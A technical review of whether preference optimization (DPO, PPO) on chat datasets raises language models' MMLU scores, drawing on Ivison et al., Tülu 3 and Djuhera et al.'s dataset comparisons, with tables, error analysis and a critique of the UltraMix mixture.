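# Does preference optimization on chat data raise scores on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU?

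## What preference optimization trains and what MMLU tests

Preference optimization is a training stage in which a language model learns to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use it mainly to make chat assistants more helpful, usually with prompts from general conversation and instruction-following. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and a standard measure of how much a language model knows. Whether preference optimization on chat data also raises MMLU scores matters for choosing training data and for judging whether a higher score reflects more knowledge.

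Preference optimization on most chat datasets changes the MMLU score by about a point or less, while chat scores rise much more. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one 13-billion-parameter model separately on 14 preference datasets. The model scored 55.4% on MMLU before this training and between 54.7% and 55.7% afterwards, depending on the dataset. Its average on instruction-following tests rose by as much as 8.6 points, and its truthfulness score by as much as 12.7.

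Some broader preference-training recipes do raise MMLU scores. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with a preference stage of more than 270,000 pairs. That stage raised the MMLU score of the 8-billion-parameter model by 2.8 points, the 70-billion model by 4.4 and the 405-billion model by 2.2. The smallest model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose more, from 12.4% to 33.5%.

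Scores can also fall. Researchers call it an alignment tax when training a model to be helpful, harmless or preferred by users reduces some of its general ability. A model may gain on one test and lose on another. In one training stage, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 gained 4.4 points on MMLU but lost 3.1 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

### The order of training

Pretraining first teaches a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as law or chemistry comes from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers until it responds to requests as an assistant would. Preference optimization normally comes next. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks such as mathematics and code where a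 program can check the answer.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, a later family of open models, both follow this order, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) provides some experimental support for the order, reporting that a 7-billion-parameter model had better overall results when it went through preference training before RLVR than when it went straight from SFT to RLVR.

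This report measures gains and losses from the starting model, which is the model just before preference optimization. Comparing a finished assistant with its pretrained base would mix the effects of every training stage. In Tülu 3, it matters less whether the end point is before or after RLVR, because RLVR changed MMLU by half a point or less at all three model sizes.

### Preference pairs and the two ways to train on them

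A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. For example, the prompt might be a request to explain in exactly three paragraphs why leaves change colour in autumn. The chosen answer explains in three paragraphs that chlorophyll breaks down and yellow pigments show through, while the rejected answer gives the same explanation in five. Lambert and colleagues made nearly 20,000 such pairs. They took a prompt with an answer that met its constraint, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite the prompt to relax the constraint, and used the answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected answer.

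Both answers in the leaf example contain the same facts, so the pair teaches the model to follow a format but teaches it no botany. Other pairs come closer to what an exam tests because the rejected answer contains a false statement or a calculation error. Developers can deliberately increase the difference in quality between the two answers, called the pair's answer contrast. For 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one.

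The older way to train on pairs goes through a reward model. This is typically a copy of the starting model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training on the pairs pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. The language model then writes its own answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to where it began, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it has seen. The full objective is

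$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The prompts in this step need not come from the preference data, so a developer can choose them separately.

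Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the PPO objective has an exact solution: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

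The normalizing term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is too expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, however, and both answers in a pair share a prompt. The standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

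Here $D$ is the preference dataset, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen starting model assigns to it. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. As in the PPO objective, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

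Before the first update, both ratios equal 1, the bracket inside $\sigma$ is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 6. The bracket becomes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had dropped by 2 and the rejected answer's by 12, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes. Each update widens the gap most for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer, to counter the bias towards long answers in human and model preferences.

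With PPO, the model learns from answers it writes during training, while DPO uses a fixed set of answers, so it takes less compute and is simpler to run. Neither objective includes a term for picking the right letter in an exam. If training on chat pairs changes an MMLU score, it does so because the same parameters produce the chat answers and the exam answers. Such a change, on a kind of question the training did not target, is called transfer.

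### UltraFeedback

One preference dataset, UltraFeedback, recurs throughout the open research. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources:

- 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and posted online;
- 10,000 from UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues;
- 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model had rewritten to make them harder;
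- the rest from FLAN, a compilation of classic language-processing tasks, from TruthfulQA, and from FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models so that the answers would differ in quality. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. To turn scores into pairs, Lambert and colleagues, who rebuilt the procedure with newer models, averaged each answer's four scores. They used the answer with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

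A dataset's prompt coverage is the range of subjects and task types among its prompts. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of several datasets into 12 categories, and it classified 49% of UltraFeedback's prompts as information seeking. This category only partly resembles MMLU, because it includes requests for explanations and summaries as well as factual questions. GPT-4 also had no answer key when it rated responses to the 40,000 prompts from ShareGPT, UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, so a confident wrong answer could become the chosen response.

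Another hazard is that training data may contain test questions. Cui and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for questions from three chat tests and removed 48 matches, but they did not search thoroughly for questions from other tests. The dataset also includes TruthfulQA questions, which Lambert and colleagues removed, so a higher TruthfulQA score after training on the unfiltered version proves little. Ordinary chat logs can contain test questions too. Lambert and colleagues found that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations, overlapped with 10.3% of MMLU, and they left it out of their training data.

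### MMLU and the two ways of marking it

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes MMLU, a test built from questions that students collected from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing examination and the Graduate Record Examination. Every question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates that experts would score about 89.8%. The test set has at least 100 questions in each subject and 14,079 in total, although *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running such tests, lists 14,042. MMLU's stated purpose was to measure knowledge acquired during pretraining, which is one reason to expect later training on chat data to change scores little.

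One sample question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the right answer is B.

Under option scoring, the prompt names the subject, usually shows five solved questions, and then gives the new question followed by "Answer:". The examiner compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything. If A is wrong and the model gives it 46% and B 41%, the question is marked wrong, just as it would be if A had received 99%. Gu and colleagues also describe a variant for weaker models that compares the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the letters.

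Written-answer scoring lets the model reason before it answers. The prompt that Lambert and colleagues adopted instructs the model to summarize its reasoning briefly and then give a letter in a set phrase. The same model might write that 100 minus 25 is 75 and that the list includes both ends, so the answer is B. A program searches for the set phrase, tries looser patterns if the phrase is missing, and marks the answer correct.

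Preference optimization changes how a model writes, so it can change the model's score on written-answer tests without changing its knowledge. For example, the model may reason at greater length or use the expected closing phrase more reliably. In one comparison by Lambert and colleagues, DPO appeared to help or hurt depending on the wording of the prompt. Comparisons across papers are even riskier. Gu and colleagues list published scores for Llama 3 8B that range from 60.2% to 78.6% on the same science exam because of differences in set-up. A gain is meaningful only if the starting model and the trained model were tested under identical conditions.

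### The other tests

Studies of preference optimization rarely report MMLU alone. Nine other tests come up often.

| Test | Contents |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | An extended version of MMLU with ten options per question |
| GPQA | Very hard multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 of the harder questions from grade-school science exams, mostly with four options |
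| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems with a numerical answer |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that people tend to get wrong because of common misconceptions |
| PopQA | Short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, with no options to choose from |
| IFEval | Instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as a number of paragraphs |
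| AlpacaEval | Everyday user requests; a judge model compares each answer with that of a reference model |

MMLU-Pro, GPQA and ARC-Challenge are the benchmarks most similar to MMLU. PopQA is a useful addition because a model cannot find the right answer by eliminating wrong options. GSM8K and MATH depend more on working through steps than on recall. IFEval and AlpacaEval measure what chat data trains most directly, such as following an instruction to write three paragraphs. In the Tülu 3 project, MMLU was among the tests that guided the choice of training data, but the team did not look at MMLU-Pro or GPQA scores during development. Those two scores are therefore better evidence of whether gains transfer to other tests.

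### How large a change has to be

Many of the reported changes in MMLU are fractions of a point, and some of them are noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model that scores a share $p$ on $n$ questions then has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.0041$$

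or 0.41 percentage points at 62% accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from about 61.2% to 62.8%. Smaller tests are much less precise. A model at 55% on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge has a standard error of 1.45 points.

For two independent scores near 62% the errors combine to $\sqrt{0.41^2+0.41^2}$, or 0.58 points. This overstates the uncertainty when both models answer the same questions, as a model before and after preference training does. Most questions are then right both times or wrong both times, and they add almost nothing to the uncertainty of the difference. If 5% of the answers flip between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is

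$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{paired}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.05}{14{,}042}} \approx 0.0019$$

or 0.19 points. In numbers of questions, 5% is 702. If 386 of them flip from wrong to right and 316 from right to wrong, the score rises by half a point, which is more than two and a half standard errors. With 10% of answers flipping the standard error would be 0.27 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise finds that controlled comparisons of this kind can detect differences several times smaller than ordinary ones.

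The paired calculation needs the result for every question, but published tables usually give only totals. Djuhera and colleagues report that a model based on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 62.30% to 62.53% after DPO on UltraFeedback, and to 63.47% after DPO on the Tülu 3 pairs. The 0.23-point rise is within the noise on either calculation. The 1.17-point rise is two standard errors if one treats the scores as independent, and about six on the paired calculation if 5% of answers flipped.

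These figures are lower limits. When the model writes out its answers, random sampling adds more error unless the evaluator always takes the most probable continuation. Lambert and colleagues also average over the 57 subjects instead of the questions, which gives small subjects extra weight and makes the error somewhat larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

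The calculation also treats both models as fixed, but the trained model depends partly on chance. A second run on the same pairs in a different random order would produce slightly different parameters and a slightly different score, and with PPO the model's sampled answers would differ as well. Only repeating the training can remove this variation, which takes a lot of compute; adding test questions does not help.

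The 14 datasets of Ivison and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much MMLU scores vary by chance between training runs. The 14 scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, which includes real differences between datasets as well as chance, so the variation from chance alone was probably no larger. Combining 0.25 with the paired error of 0.19, as the root of the sum of squares, gives 0.31 points. By this estimate, a single training run has to move MMLU by about 0.6 points, or twice the combined error, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

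## Comparisons of preference datasets on the same starting model

The simplest way to test whether the choice of preference data affects MMLU scores is to train copies of one starting model on different datasets, keeping the training method and the test the same. Ivison and colleagues did this with 14 datasets and one main model. Djuhera and colleagues used five datasets and eight models, and also sorted the prompts by type of task. Both groups trained with DPO and graded MMLU by option scoring.

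### Fourteen datasets on one model

Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by applying SFT to Meta's Llama 2. The preferences in their datasets come from human annotators, votes on web forums, or language models. They used UltraFeedback twice, once with pairs built from GPT-4's overall score for each answer and once from the average of GPT-4's separate ratings.

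| Dataset | Source | Pairs | MMLU | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 55.4 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 55.4 | 62.2 | 45.6 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 44.6 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 43.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
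| AlpacaFarm (human) | Human | 9,686 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 44.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 45.4 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 45.2 |
| AlpacaFarm (GPT-4) | Synthetic | 19,465 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 46.3 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 46.1 |
| Orca | Synthetic | 12,859 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 46.2 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 47.8 |
| UltraFeedback (overall score) | Synthetic | 60,908 | 55.6 | 67.6 | 51.1 |
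| UltraFeedback (separate ratings) | Synthetic | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 52.8 |

The 14 MMLU scores average 55.35, almost exactly the score before training. Four datasets raised the score, two left it unchanged and eight lowered it. Only HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, changed it by more than 0.3 points. It lowered the score by 0.7 points, slightly more than the 0.6 that chance could plausibly produce. However, when Ivison and colleagues trained on a subset of 60,908 HH-RLHF pairs, the score was 55.2, so the full dataset's result may be partly due to chance.

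They also cut two other large datasets, StackExchange and Nectar, to 60,908 pairs. This lowered the MMLU score after training on StackExchange from 55.7 to 55.3 and raised the score after training on Nectar from 55.3 to 55.6. Using more pairs from the same dataset therefore did not consistently raise the score. The largest dataset in the table is more than 70 times the size of the smallest, but the MMLU scores after training on them differ by at most 0.4 points.

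The training was strong enough to change the model in ways other than improving truthfulness and instruction following. Training on the 2024 Chatbot Arena data, which records volunteers' choices between two chatbots, lowered the average score on two safety tests from 91.8 to 58.1, while the MMLU score rose by 0.3 points.

Some of the datasets also contain much factual or technical material. Training on half a million pairs from StackExchange, a network of specialist question-and-answer forums, added only 0.3 points to the MMLU score. Each pair in PRM800k contrasts a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, so the chosen answer is better in substance, not just style. Training on it raised the average of two reasoning tests from 47.8 to 49.7 but left MMLU at 55.3.

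Ivison and colleagues concluded that existing public preference data is most useful for improving chat abilities and style, and less useful for teaching a model new facts. Their truthfulness results are compatible with this conclusion. In their version of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer, and two classifiers judge whether it is truthful and informative. A model can score higher by learning to question false premises or avoid overconfident claims, without learning any new facts. The team had removed TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback, so those questions cannot explain the dataset's high score. But they did not test directly whether the gains came from style.

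The flat MMLU result also does not hold for every starting model. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its MMLU score rose from 58.0 to 59.4. The same data had lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score by 0.1 points. Two models are too few to tell whether the newer model, its smaller size or chance made the difference, but a gain of 1.4 points is too large to dismiss.

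### Five datasets on eight models

Djuhera and colleagues published their comparison in November 2025, using more recent models. For their two main experiments they applied SFT to Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B with the Tülu 3 instruction data, and then trained a separate copy of each on every preference dataset:

- TuluDPO, the 272,898 pairs from the preference stage of Tülu 3, which include many UltraFeedback prompts;
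- ORPO, a mixture of 44,218 pairs from several public sources, which shares its name with a training method;
- UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs;
- HelpSteer2, a successor to the HelpSteer data in the previous table, with 10,681 prompts and human ratings of the answers;
- Code-Preference-Pairs, with about 55,000 pairs of working and deliberately broken programs.

| Model and test | Before | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 | Code only |
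|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 62.30 | 63.47 | 62.31 | 62.53 | 62.04 | 59.96 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 46.84 | 56.78 | 52.26 | 50.26 | 47.43 | 56.15 |
| Llama, IFEval | 72.45 | 80.35 | 71.65 | 71.59 | 73.93 | 69.90 |
| Llama, MATH | 12.08 | 22.66 | 20.39 | 18.81 | 14.88 | 15.11 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 72.41 | 73.10 | 73.12 | 73.32 | 72.38 | 72.82 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 51.64 | 54.46 | 53.53 | 53.95 | 52.27 | 52.10 |
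| Qwen, IFEval | 68.06 | 78.04 | 73.02 | 75.74 | 70.16 | 71.05 |
| Qwen, MATH | 36.21 | 43.13 | 41.92 | 39.19 | 37.72 | 36.34 |

Among the four general datasets, only TuluDPO changed Llama's MMLU score by more than chance could plausibly explain. Its gain of 1.17 points is less than half of the 2.8 points that Lambert and colleagues reported for their own 8-billion-parameter model after training on the same pairs. They used written-answer scoring, which may account for part of the gap. On Qwen, TuluDPO, ORPO and UltraFeedback each raised the score by 0.7 to 0.9 points, slightly above the noise, and HelpSteer2 again had no visible effect.

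Scores on other benchmarks changed much more. TuluDPO raised MATH scores by 10.6 points on Llama and 6.9 on Qwen, and IFEval scores by 7.9 and 10.0. UltraFeedback raised Llama's MATH score by 6.7 points even though it has few mathematics prompts. MATH is scored on written solutions, so some of this gain may reflect a change in how the model writes.

Results on MMLU-Pro were similar to those on MMLU. None of the five datasets changed either model's score by as much as a point. The largest gain was 0.90 points, for Llama after training on TuluDPO.

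Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six smaller or similar-sized models whose developers had released SFT versions. TuluDPO raised MMLU on all six, by 0.03 to 1.16 points, and its average gain over all eight models was 0.73 points. HelpSteer2 lowered the score on five of the six, although two of these losses were less than 0.1 points.

The ORPO and UltraFeedback results for these six models are harder to interpret because their averages are swapped between the summary table and the detailed tables, so one set of labels must be wrong. This matters most for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face. In the detailed tables, its MMLU score fell from 54.24 to 50.23 after training on UltraFeedback and rose to 54.90 after ORPO. It also fell to 50.30 after HelpSteer2 and 50.33 after the code data. These three datasets have so little in common that their subject matter is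 unlikely to explain the same roughly four-point loss. An interaction between this model and the training setup seems more likely.

### Why information-seeking prompts did not raise the score

Djuhera and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to sort the samples into 12 task categories and to rate how difficult and how well written each prompt was. The categories come from *Magpie* (2024), which describes a method for generating synthetic instructions. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of SFT data by much of the same team, reports that the labelling failed on fewer than 3% of samples. The procedure therefore nearly always returned a usable label, but this does not show that the labels were correct.

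| Dataset | Information seeking | Mathematics | Coding | Reasoning | MMLU change, Llama | MMLU change, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 38.3% | 16.7% | 12.4% | 9.1% | +1.17 | +0.69 |
| ORPO | 37.6% | 28.9% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.01 | +0.71 |
| UltraFeedback | 49.1% | 3.6% | 13.4% | 9.8% | +0.23 | +0.91 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.8% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 3.4% | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | −2.34 | +0.41 |

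HelpSteer2 did not raise the MMLU score on either main model, and UltraFeedback barely raised it on Llama, although about half of the prompts in both datasets seek information. This suggests that practice in answering factual questions does not improve MMLU. The share of mathematics prompts also predicts little about the score. On Qwen, UltraFeedback and ORPO ended within 0.2 points of each other, although ORPO has eight times the share of mathematics prompts.

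This is partly because the category describes what the user wants, not the subject. Requests to explain contract law and the rules of a video game can both count as information seeking. A dataset could therefore consist largely of information-seeking prompts and still cover few of MMLU's 57 subjects. Djuhera and colleagues did not count how many prompts fall under each subject.

In absolute numbers rather than shares, TuluDPO contains roughly 104,000 information-seeking prompts, UltraFeedback 30,000, ORPO 17,000 and HelpSteer2 5,000. The MMLU changes on Llama follow exactly this order, but on Qwen, UltraFeedback and ORPO both did slightly better than TuluDPO. The Llama ordering is weak evidence that the number of information-seeking prompts matters, because there are only four datasets and every other quantity also grows with dataset size.

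Even a prompt about chemistry gives no training in chemistry if the chosen answer is no more accurate than the rejected one. Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers in each pair with FsfairX, an existing reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs were probably near-ties, and in HelpSteer2 most score differences were close to zero. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so its scores are not fully independent, and disagreement with them does not prove that a label is wrong.

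Removing the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed nevertheless helped. Djuhera and colleagues retrained both main models on the remaining pairs, with these results on MMLU:

| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 63.47 | 64.14 | 73.10 | 73.28 |
| ORPO | 62.31 | 62.96 | 73.12 | 73.36 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.53 | 62.96 | 73.32 | 73.47 |
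| HelpSteer2 | 62.04 | 62.77 | 72.38 | 73.38 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 59.96 | 60.02 | 72.82 | 72.85 |

All ten scores rose, by 0.41 points on average. Most of the individual gains are small enough to be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain ten rises out of ten, even with the shared starting models and test questions. The filtered datasets were also smaller, so extra data cannot explain the improvement. The filter may have changed the mix of subjects somewhat, because it removed more pairs from some task categories than from others. Still, better-ordered answers improved MMLU by about as much as switching from one general dataset to another often did.

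### Training on code alone

Code-Preference-Pairs is the clearest test of narrow prompt coverage, because all its prompts are about programming. The chosen answer is a working program with explanatory comments, and the rejected answer is a version with inserted bugs. Training on it raised scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from 57.9% to 70.7% for Llama and from 72.7% to 84.5% for Qwen.

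Llama's scores fell on other benchmarks, by 2.3 points on MMLU and 9.9 on ARC-Challenge (from 54.95 to 45.05). It also lost 7.0 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday description, and 6.5 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Its GSM8K score hardly changed, going from 76.2% to 76.4%.

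Given this pattern, Llama may not have forgotten any science. GSM8K requires a written solution, while on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag the evaluation software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the full text of each option. Training only on programs could disturb the probabilities of ordinary sentences while leaving most of the model's knowledge in place. Djuhera and colleagues did not test this, for instance by having the model write answers to the same science questions.

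The TruthfulQA results are a second reason for caution about what these scores measure. The code data raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 9.3 points, almost as much as TuluDPO did. Pairs of working and broken programs contain almost nothing about popular misconceptions, so the gain is very unlikely to reflect better knowledge of them.

Qwen, by contrast, gained 0.4 points on MMLU and 0.3 on ARC-Challenge, although it lost 2.7 on WinoGrande. Of the six other models, four lost points on MMLU and two gained. Apertus 8B lost 2.9, SmolLM2 1.7B lost 2.0, and OLMo 2 1B lost 0.5. SmolLM3 lost 3.9, but it did just as badly after training on two other datasets. OLMo 2 7B and Instella 3B each gained about 0.2.

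Narrow data can lower a knowledge score, but it does not always do so. The comparison does not explain why Llama and Qwen differed. Both had received the same SFT data and DPO settings, so the difference may come from their pretraining or architecture. The result gives developers more reason to include general prompts to protect against lower knowledge scores than to expect those prompts to add knowledge.

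### UltraMix, a filtered and rebalanced mixture

Djuhera and colleagues then tried to build a better dataset from the five. They kept pairs whose prompt the labelling model had rated good or excellent and whose chosen answer had a higher FsfairX score than the rejected one. They dropped the easiest prompts and pairs whose chosen answer scored in the lowest quarter of its dataset. For the code data, they kept only the top fifth. After they removed duplicate prompts, about 170,000 pairs remained.

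Models trained on this first version were worse at following instructions and writing programs than those trained on TuluDPO. The team therefore added about 17,000 pairs and then 3,000 with information-seeking or reasoning prompts. The final set, called UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO.

| Training data | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.30 | 72.41 |
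| TuluDPO | 63.47 | 73.10 |
| First version, 170,000 pairs | 63.27 | 73.53 |
| Second version, 187,000 pairs | 64.19 | 73.92 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 64.61 | 74.01 |

UltraMix raised MMLU by 2.3 points on Llama and 1.6 on Qwen. It also beat TuluDPO on all six other models, and its average gain across the eight starting models was 1.7 points. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Llama gained 2.9 and 3.4 points respectively, and Qwen gained 1.3 and 2.1. The MMLU gains are the largest and most consistent in either study, and they show that preference data can raise scores on an option-scored knowledge test by more than noise.

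The gains may be somewhat overstated, however, because the team revised the mixture after seeing scores on the same tests they used for the final comparison. MMLU was one of those tests, although the team was trying to fix a different weakness. Their recipe also doesn't include a check for test questions among the selected pairs.

The composition of UltraMix only weakly supports wider coverage as the explanation for the gain, although the score rose each time the team added pairs to fill gaps in the mixture. Information-seeking prompts make up 32.7% of UltraMix, compared with 38.3% of TuluDPO, and the share of reasoning prompts is also lower. The share of coding prompts is higher, at 20.7% compared with 12.4%. UltraMix is largely a filtered version of TuluDPO, which supplies 81% of it, with some material from the other four datasets.

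The team's experiments with parts of the recipe do not settle the matter. Each of the following versions leaves out at least one step:

| Selection | Llama, MMLU | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by order of answer scores only | 63.42 | 72.90 |
| Filter by prompt quality only | 63.35 | 73.17 |
| Prompt quality and task balance, without the answer filter | 62.69 | 73.05 |
| Full recipe | 64.61 | 74.01 |

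No single filter clearly improved on unfiltered TuluDPO. Without the answer filter, Llama scored 1.9 points lower than with the full recipe and Qwen scored 1.0 lower, so the order of the answers mattered even with balanced tasks. The team balanced the tasks between the first version and the final one, and scores rose by 1.3 points on Llama and 0.5 on Qwen.

But that step changed the quantity and quality of the data as well as the balance of tasks, because it added 20,000 pairs, many of them selected for high answer scores. The main text describes the first 17,000 additions as mathematics and code, whereas the appendix describes them as high-scoring pairs from all five sources. The published shares fit the appendix better, because mathematics and code together stayed at about 40% of the mixture. The shares by source also imply that the dataset lost around 17,000 UltraFeedback pairs between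 the first version and the last, probably because the team removed duplicates again and kept the copy with the higher score.

UltraMix therefore confounds filtering for quality with widening coverage. To separate their effects, the team would have had to make two mixtures, each adding 20,000 pairs to the first version. One would add pairs that fill gaps in the task mix, and the other would add random pairs from the same pool of well-scored pairs. Only a difference between the two mixtures' results would be evidence that coverage matters.

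### Other differences between datasets

Comparisons among ready-made datasets have the same difficulty. When the starting model, method and test are the same, a reliable difference in MMLU must come from the data or from how well the training settings suit the data. Such a comparison can show whether TuluDPO, for example, is a better choice than HelpSteer2 for a given model and set-up, but it does not identify which property of the data was responsible.

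Dataset size may explain some of the differences, partly because it determines how much training a model receives. In their main experiments, Djuhera and colleagues trained on each dataset once, updating the model after every 128 pairs. That amounts to about 2,130 updates for TuluDPO but only 83 for HelpSteer2, which may have changed the models too little to affect MMLU much. The amount of training cannot explain the damage from the code data, though, because Llama received about 430 updates on that data and 475 on UltraFeedback, with very different results.

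Training settings can favour one dataset over another. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes separately on the Olmo 3 preference data and UltraFeedback, using many combinations of $\beta$ and learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The best settings for one dataset did not carry over to the other. For a 4-billion-parameter model on the Olmo 3 data, the gap in chat quality between the best and worst settings was larger than the whole benefit of DPO, and the worst settings left the model below its starting point.

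Both dataset comparisons are open to this objection. Ivison and colleagues chose their settings in trial runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback and used them for all 14 datasets. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen with the Tülu 3 project's settings, which may have favored TuluDPO. Judging settings by chat quality raises a related problem. Mahadik and colleagues found that, for the 4-billion-parameter model, the learning rate with the best average on seven fixed tests, including ARC-Challenge and GPQA, was five times the best rate for chat. They did not test MMLU, so it is unknown how much its score depends on these choices.

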